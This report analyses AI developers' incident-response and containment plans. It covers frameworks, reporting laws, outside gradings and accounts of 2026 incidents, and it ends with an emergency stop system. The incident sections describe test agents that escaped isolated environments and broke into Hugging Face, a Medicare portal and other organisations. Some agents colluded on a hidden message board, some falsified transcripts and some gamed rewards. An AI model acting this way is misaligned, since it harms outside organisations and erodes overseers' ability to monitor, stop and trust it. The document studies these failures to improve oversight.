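Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Two of its four thresholds cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one covers automated research, and one covers misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. The last applies when people rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive systems and could plausibly sabotage them. Anthropic recommends that a developer in this position make a strong argument that its models won't carry out sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe. The argument could rest on restricted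 access, code review, capability tests, monitoring, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive anyone. All of these make sabotage less likely or easier to notice. Anthropic does not describe what its staff would do immediately after noticing sabotage.

The policy's governance section has eight items, and none is a procedure for responding to an incident. The closest is a process for employees to report that the company has broken its own policy. Anthropic promises to investigate such a report promptly, correct the problem and, if it involves a material safety risk, promptly tell the board. This process would help if a manager skipped a required test, but it isn't designed for a model that has started copying itself to another company's servers.

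Most of the deadlines in the policy concern reports. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the regular reports, and the officer also approves decisions to train or release models. These arrangements are sensible for decisions that can wait a few weeks, but the policy doesn't state who may shut down a model at night or what evidence they would need.

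In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and said it would run exercises to make sure it was ready. The scenarios included a security breach involving model weights and a severe jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic promised to write these procedures but did not describe any existing ones. The governance section of the later version 3.4 contains neither such a promise nor a description of procedures.

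Anthropic may have moved the material instead of dropping it. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's new law. The framework describes how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that this framework is for legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains the company's own view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Someone who read only the scaling policy would therefore underestimate how much Anthropic has written about incidents. Leaving incident procedures out of a statement of best practice is still odd, since in nuclear power they form two of the five levels of defence in depth.

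Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI models search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by other AI systems. In an emergency, good logs would greatly shorten an investigation. But if the model reading the logs is closely related to the model it monitors, both may have the same flaw, which would be a common-cause failure. Anthropic recognises a version of this danger and warns that AI systems might manipulate key evidence once they do much of the research behind risk assessments.

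The policy also no longer commits Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing development for months, though critics can answer that every company could use it at once. It has little bearing on contingency plans, because switching off one misbehaving model for an afternoon would barely delay a company in a competition that lasts years. A company could reject long pauses and still give its night staff clear authority to stop a model.

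### OpenAI

One of OpenAI's two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that go with them. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The April 2025 text is therefore a dated guide to how OpenAI would act.

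The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In the newer document's two pages on incidents, OpenAI says it maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Afterwards the company works on the root cause and may hold a review. It has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents.

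This describes an existing procedure, which is better than promising to write one. But the response plan is not public, so outsiders know that OpenAI has severity levels but not what they are or what happens at each one. OpenAI also writes that staff escalate and remedy incidents "as appropriate". A supervisor at the depot who was given that instruction would still have to decide whether an oddly steady gauge justified stopping a pipeline.

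OpenAI gave a little more detail in its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In the answer, which appears in FLI's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company said that its plans had escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, and that it had built in lessons from earlier incidents. An on-call rotation means that someone should be available to respond outside working hours. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the answer, though a false answer this specific would embarrass the company.

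OpenAI's plan lists several ways the company could learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, and notification by regulators or the press. The company also defines three tiers of loss-of-control risk. At the middle tier, a model can reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its written reasoning. For such a model, automated monitoring is like the gauge at Buncefield, which showed a steady level while the tank filled. The other channels would still work, so the plan doesn't depend entirely on the barrier that may have failed. They are probably slower, though, and harm has usually begun by the time a journalist contacts the company.

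| | Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported breach of the policy, or a model with much greater risks | A potential safety incident, by criteria that are not public |
| Action | Investigate and correct the breach, or publish a risk analysis | Judge the severity, notify teams, investigate, and contain if necessary |
| Person in charge | The Responsible Scaling Officer for the policy, nobody for an incident | Response teams, with no post named |
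| Deadline | "Promptly" for a breach, 30 days for the analysis | None for containment, legal deadlines for reports |
| Exercises | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Existing or promised | An existing process for breaches of policy | An existing incident plan, unpublished |

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year, and Anthropic's 2025 policy also included emergency exercises. Both companies have since published documents that don't mention such practice. They may still run drills, but nobody can use the later documents to hold either company to a schedule.

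### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has the same conditional structure, with tests that warn when a model approaches a "critical capability level". The Future of Life Institute found no information on the company's framework for reporting serious incidents, but it did find a passage on warning governments. If Google DeepMind judges that a model has reached one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the authorities. This passage specifies a trigger and an action, but the company itself decides whether the trigger has occurred, sets no deadline and only "aims" to act.

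Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level and restrict access to a small number of experts. The commitment is firm, but its trigger is again an assessment of what the model can do. Meta also published the weights of its main models for years, and no company can switch off a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. For those models, nearly all the protection had to come before release, because most of the measures on the right-hand side of the bow-tie were unavailable.

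xAI's framework of August 2025 reads more like an emergency plan than the other two. If the company learned of an imminent threat of a very harmful event, including loss of control, it might cut off the user accounts involved. It might also temporarily shut down the whole system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. These are the right kinds of action for a containment plan. Each is only something xAI "may" do, though, and an engineer with a suspicious model in front of them would still have to find someone willing to decide what was unjustifiable.

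### Three outside gradings

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see exactly where. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

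The low totals need careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues measured only whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they graded the frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026. Their detailed findings are more informative about contingency plans than the totals are. They describe measures against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped", because companies mostly list research they hope to do. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision.

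The gap between the median and the best practice was widest in governance, at 20% compared with 75%. Governance covers who decides and who checks, and the researchers suggest that companies can borrow much of it from older industries. A developer can already name the person authorized to switch off a deceptive model, even though the science for reliably detecting one doesn't exist yet.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies more broadly. It collects public information and survey answers, and outside experts give letter grades on the American scale. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which concerns the risk of catastrophe from very advanced AI, and none had in the previous edition. The reviewers concluded that no company had shown a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

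That conclusion is mainly about prevention. A company could have no convincing way to control a future model and still be good at shutting down its current ones, or the reverse. FLI has campaigned for a halt to the most advanced AI development, so its choice of what to measure is unlikely to favour the companies, although outside reviewers do the grading.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked Anthropic first, ahead of its competitors in five of six areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received an overall grade of C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development. xAI failed despite its comparatively direct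 language about shutting systems down, but one paragraph on emergencies can hardly make up for weaknesses everywhere else.

Only Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safety practices for advanced AI, graded containment plans as a separate item. In August 2026 it assessed five developers on six practices from its own standard, and the news site TechCrunch reported the results. According to Inc. Russia's summary, Guidelight requires a containment plan to set out which permissions to revoke when a model tries to escape control, who may keep working with the model and under what conditions, and when to switch it off completely.

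OpenAI did best on this item with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta did worst. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), OpenAI earned its score because it had suspended work, including training, several times after safety incidents and had described what it would require before restarting. Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents of this kind. The score therefore reflects OpenAI's response to past incidents. Actual suspensions are in some ways better evidence than a written plan because they are harder to fake, but a careful company with no incidents could not have earned those points.

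Anthropic came first in the SaferAI and FLI gradings but tied for last on Guidelight's containment item. These results are consistent because Guidelight asked a much narrower question. An overall safety grade reveals very little about which developer could stop a model in an emergency. Alaska had a similar problem with Alyeska's elaborate oil spill plan.

### The case for keeping plans private

All three gradings rely largely or wholly on what companies publish or choose to disclose, and the companies object that they have more than this. A Google spokesperson said that Guidelight's report did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but did not answer a question about whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta would not say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risks. Assodigitale reports that OpenAI answered more directly, saying it had a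 process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work or taking it offline, and had used that process.

It is fair to object that a developer with no published containment plan may have a private one, but Guidelight did not claim otherwise. Suppose half of all developers have a containment plan, 70% of those keep it private, and 95% of developers without one have published nothing that resembles one. Finding nothing in public then raises the chance that a developer has no plan from 50% to only about 58%.

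Asking a company directly whether it has a plan should reveal more than checking what it has published, because it can answer yes without disclosing any details. If 70% of developers with a plan would confirm it when asked, and no developer without a plan would claim one, then a refusal to answer raises the chance that there is no plan from about 58% to about 82%. But if the company doesn't publish and doesn't answer for the same reason, such as a legal department that forbids both publishing and talking to reporters, the refusal adds no information and the chance stays at about 58%. These numbers are invented. Google's and Meta's silence probably falls between the two cases.

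Legal departments have good reasons to be cautious about what a developer publishes. According to Inc. Russia, Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told TechCrunch that a company could be sued for misleading advertising if it failed to keep very specific public commitments. A developer that takes an hour to suspend a model has broken a promise to do so within ten minutes, but not a promise to "respond as appropriate". California's law is another reason for caution, since it prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, though it makes an exception for statements made in good faith.

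Security is another reason not to publish a full containment plan, because an attacker could learn from it which systems the response team depends on. AI models also learn from public text, so a plan posted online could end up in the training data of the model it is supposed to contain. In this respect AI developers have a harder problem than the older industries, where the hazard, such as stored petrol, can't learn from an emergency plan.

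These reasons justify withholding passwords, network diagrams and the exact behaviour that sets off an alarm, but not which post has authority to stop a model, whether someone fills it at all hours, or when the last exercise was held and how long it took. American nuclear plants keep their security arrangements secret, but their neighbours can read about evacuation zones and the results of exercises. The legal argument can also favour disclosure, because if a developer is afraid to promise a ten-minute response that might take an hour, the public has a reason to know that.

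Outsiders also cannot find the mistakes in a plan they cannot see. Because Alyeska's plan listed quantities, its reviewers could see that the equipment was too small. BP's Gulf plan listed animals that do not live in the Gulf, and readers noticed only because they had access to the plan. From the two public pages, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's incident plan is excellent or tells staff to coordinate over a messaging system that the misbehaving model can also read.

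Companies could let outsiders check a plan without publishing it. Anthropic is giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and is in early discussions with other organisations. If that team could read the incident procedures, watch an unannounced drill and publish an opinion, it would do roughly what federal evaluators do near American nuclear plants. Anthropic's scaling policy already provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. It also provides for a yearly review of whether the company followed its procedures, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without checking whether the shutdown mechanism works.

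### Duties to report and duties to respond

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also report such incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

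New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for the report. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

| | First report due | What the developer must do about responding |
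|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Publish how it responds to critical incidents, and follow that |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Publish a framework similar to California's |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Include in the report what it has done or will do in response |

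All of these deadlines are for notifying the government, and none is for bringing a model under control. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Macondo blowout, BP could have complied by reporting it on the last day, when about 900,000 barrels of oil were already in the Gulf. A model that quietly copies data is much harder to notice than a burning oil rig, and the 15 days begin only once the developer discovers the incident.

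SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls also qualifies, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting or deceiving anyone might not qualify. The regulator could therefore receive few reports in a year with many near misses, even though near misses show whether safeguards work with the least harm.

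Reporting duties do have some effect on readiness. A company can't report an incident within 72 hours unless someone is looking for incidents, someone can judge how serious they are, and a responsible person is available at any hour. Regulators who receive reports from several developers may also spot a shared weakness that no single company could see. OpenAI wrote its governance framework, which includes two pages on incidents, to satisfy the laws in California and Europe. Without those laws, the public would probably know even less about the company's response plan.

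The laws do less to ensure that the plans are good. A developer must publish how it would respond, and California can fine it up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a specific one, so the law gives developers a reason to write a framework but also to keep it vague. Alaska's rules similarly led to a thick spill plan that the state could not easily enforce.

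METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that can help developers write their plans. It is written for an imaginary developer, is based mainly on the EU code, and includes a section on readiness for serious incidents. It combines sample wording with blanks for the company to fill in, and METR states that it is not necessarily its ideal framework. A small company without a safety department could learn a lot from it, but could also copy the readiness section and release its model the next day without preparing for an incident, like the fuel depot with the borrowed plan.

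The EU code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, though the AI Act binds both companies. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to hold an exercise or show an inspector that it can shut a model down. American nuclear operators, by contrast, must hold regular exercises to keep their licences. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 with support from both parties, would require large developers to maintain a technical means of emergency shutdown.

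## What happened when AI safety layers failed in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to stop models that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests and training. The companies had usually switched off some safeguards deliberately to measure what a model could do, and the models then got out through flaws or open connections that staff had overlooked. Reporting laws set no time limit for stopping a misbehaving model. Outsiders can read the companies' accounts as accident reports and ask what investigators asked at Buncefield: who noticed, how long it took, and what people did first.

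### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could attack software. It ran many copies of the models at once as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work separately from the others, without access to the open internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

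The dates below come from the incident report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline |
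| 7 July | The tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert. Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident |
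| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the research model |

OpenAI's responders had some of the most important facts two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June they knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, and they let the test continue. The test asked models to hack, so traffic that looked like hacking was easy to accept as normal. By 5 July they had much stronger evidence and acted, but they treated the problem as a security hole. They closed the hole, told the software's maker and restarted the tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

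At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Similarly, supervisors at Buncefield kept freeing a stuck gauge, but a manager didn't know how often it stuck.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 p.m. UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the tool, but they had come close to being able to disable it as well as the barrier.

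Removing the model completely took ten days from the alert. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used that family of models, but six days later they found a version they had missed. Shutting down a model quickly requires an accurate list of where it is running.

OpenAI already had an unpublished incident plan, mentioned in its governance framework. In the August report, it said it was adding a protocol for misaligned models, with triggers for escalation and clearer rules on who may pause or end an activity. The on-call staff on 27 June were therefore probably working from a general plan, without a clear trigger for escalating this kind of event or clear authority to stop it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis in its title.

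The vague wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also left room for dispute over whether the research model had passed the "critical" level for cyberattacks. A specialist quoted in Fortune (2026) thought that, on a plain reading, it had. OpenAI did not answer that question.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They left much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's response, so the only outside check on that part came from advisers the company had hired. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about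 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts at falsification it observed altered the logs its monitors see.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

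Nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. OpenAI began searching its records of billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had written up the breach by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November.

At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day.

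Services Australia therefore heard about the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to learn of it, then knew for at least 29 days before Services Australia did. Throughout the 84 days, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that he now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company deserves credit for sending it, since it could have kept quiet.

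In July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face within a day of the alert. It may have moved faster then because Hugging Face was already investigating and could supply part of the evidence, while nobody in Australia was asking. The review was also turning up many incidents at once. Still, in its 26 August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to settle who decides about notifying affected parties. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and it took another 15 days to send the email.

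The Australian government was not well prepared either. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact, and its security staff sensibly concentrated on checking and fixing the flaw. But the prime minister's office and the country's new AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September, nine days after the email. A ministerial aide suggested contacting the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

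According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, and that it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is a large improvement on 29 days, though it is only one case and the account comes from the company.

### Three organisations and Anthropic's models

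Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

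Anthropic started the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyberattack tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by Friday, told the organisations and its test contractor on Monday, and published its account on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Once the review began, Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI did with Medicare. But the review, prompted by a competitor's accident, began about three months after the earliest cases.

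In the most serious case, the model obtained several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The quickest containment came from the public registry hosting the package, which had no part in the test and removed the package automatically after about an hour. In the third case, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself. An older model had reached the same conclusion in the most serious case but continued, so developers cannot rely on a model to stop itself.

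Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a break-in is very unlikely in any single run, but a developer that does this many runs should expect a few.

On 31 August Anthropic gave a more critical account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), saying it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside contractors. Anthropic had paused outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It had also paused, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. By the end of August both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, with new monitoring that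 could block an escape attempt and alert a person. Some high-risk training was still waiting for manual review.

Anthropic's explanation of the cause also changed. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the models' own goals and judgement. By the end of August it described them as both. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company deserves credit for publishing these revisions, but they are a reason to treat any developer's first account as provisional.

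### The pause in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). By 25 September the company had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

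The query to a chatbot presumably did almost no harm, so the response was very large relative to the harm. A cautious company would treat a near miss this way, but the response may also reflect two months of bad publicity.

OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The condition has no measurable standard, date or outside judge. If training resumes, outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company had simply waited long enough.

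OpenAI had at least planned the first step. In its August report, it had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. But it had published no rule for pausing all its most capable models.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Layer that failed | Who noticed | Delay to discovery | First action | Delay to telling those affected | Written down beforehand? |
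|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Isolated test environment | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring tool | 8 days | Stopped the tests | 1 day | Only a general incident plan |
| Medicare portal | The model's safety training, with other safeguards off | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 55 days | Recorded the breach internally | At least 29 days | No settled rule for notifying |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Isolated test environment at a contractor | Anthropic, in a later review | About 3 months for the earliest | Stopped all cyberattack tests | 3 days | No published procedure |
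| 20 September | Limits on internet access | OpenAI | 5 days at most | Stopped the training run | Unknown | Yes for the run, no for the wider pause |

The discovery delay for Hugging Face runs from the first intrusion there to the alert of 19 July. It would be 22 days if counted from the alert that staff dismissed on 27 June.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute started the tests on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 unauthorised actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so its staff had more reason to watch the traffic. It told OpenAI about the incident six days after noticing the transfers.

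### One contractor, several developers

The contractor in Anthropic's three cases was Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Its test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not, and Anthropic says that neither company knew. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI that the same kind of mistake had let OpenAI's models attack a real website. According to OpenAI, Irregular also reported related incidents at other developers.

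Anthropic and OpenAI each describe their models attacking a real website that happened to share its name with an invented target. It may have been the same website, but neither company names it.

Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, which began in OpenAI's own research environment, or in the British institute's tests. The published accounts of the Medicare breach and the incident of 20 September do not connect Irregular to either. Meta has also reported similar escapes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). So Irregular was a common cause of one group of incidents, but developers would have had a serious problem even without its involvement.

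When developers share a contractor, a failure in any given year is less likely but much worse, because it can expose all of them at once. Suppose five developers each hire a different contractor, and each contractor has a 5% chance of leaving its tests open to the internet in a given year. The chance that at least one developer is exposed is about 23%, and the chance that all five are exposed is about one in three million. If all five share one contractor, both chances are 5%. A shared contractor can also spread a warning quickly, as Irregular did within two days.

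A second shared cause was more important because it affected nearly all of these tests. To measure a model's full ability, testers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and often the usual monitoring and instructions as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked much of what happened. One decision therefore removed several layers of protection at once, and testers relied on the isolated environment to make up for them. This is like a fuel depot disconnecting a tank's gauge and cut-off switch to see how fast the tank can fill, and relying on the wall around it to contain a spill.

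This is hard to avoid, because a test with every safeguard on would measure the safeguards as much as the model. But testers can leave on a monitor that watches for escapes without blocking the task, which is roughly what Anthropic has since added.

### The cases nobody has found

These incidents are the ones that somebody discovered and disclosed. Among the victims for which this is known, only Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own, while Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. A developer that never searched its old records would probably have found fewer incidents and so appeared much safer.

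Another incident came to light in early September, when outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. The company promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training and testing, which is a partial excuse for not telling the public.

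By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching for such incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says the search went back to tests from November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. Neither search is independent, and both companies use AI models or automated tools to read more records than a human team could.

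The known harm was small, though Hugging Face lost credentials and private code and had to clean up its systems. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass tests, and OpenAI found little sign that they were hiding from human reviewers, so the developers faced a fairly easy version of the emergency. If a model were deliberately avoiding human attention, the delay could easily be much longer than eight days.

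### Stopping work and noticing the problem

An optimist can point out that both companies stopped valuable work. In August OpenAI revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" through its new safeguards (Fortune, 2026). The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's pauses became public two weeks after OpenAI's, and Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause.

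Anthropic had also stopped work before it faced outside scrutiny. In February it discarded three days of training after its model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These examples come from the company itself, but they suggest that embarrassment is not the only reason developers stop.

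A pessimist would say that most of the response was improvised after outsiders had noticed the failures. Hugging Face published first. OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review at Anthropic, which led Anthropic to alert Irregular. Irregular then told OpenAI about the attack in Irregular's tests. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching for similar incidents. Without Hugging Face's security team, several of these cases might still be unknown.

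OpenAI's tool raised the alert on 19 July in response to different activity, and the company would probably have stopped those tests regardless of what Hugging Face published. OpenAI also found Hugging Face's credentials in its own investigation, so it would probably have discovered the link within days.

The two readings describe different parts of the response. Managers took weeks or months to accept that they had a problem, but then stopped the relevant tests within hours or a day. The companies lacked a trigger for stopping more than they lacked the willingness to stop. Before managers accepted the problem, the people closest to the evidence explained it away. OpenAI's on-call staff did so on 27 June, and Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

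A strict trigger would stop some tests needlessly, since most alerts in a hacking test are presumably harmless. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. If a needless stop costs $50,000 (an invented figure), that money would have paid for 80 to 300 of them. This comparison leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and the weeks of lost training. A rule to stop any test when supposedly isolated agents were found communicating with each other would have applied on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

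## Exercises, stop systems and response proposals for AI

In 2026, managers stopped the tests within hours or a day of accepting that they had a problem. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research job in well under a minute, and other companies sell similar tools. A bill in Congress would let the government order a shutdown. Researchers have also proposed ways to prepare for emergencies that are too large for one developer to handle.

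### Control Room

OpenAI announced its stop system on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing, and can stop any of these jobs.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains how OpenAI can stop a job through a system called Control Room. When researchers start a job, Control Room gives their program an identification number. The program sends this number with each request for model output, and the computers that run the model check with Control Room that the job is still allowed before they respond. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room blocks the request, and the model produces no more output for that job.

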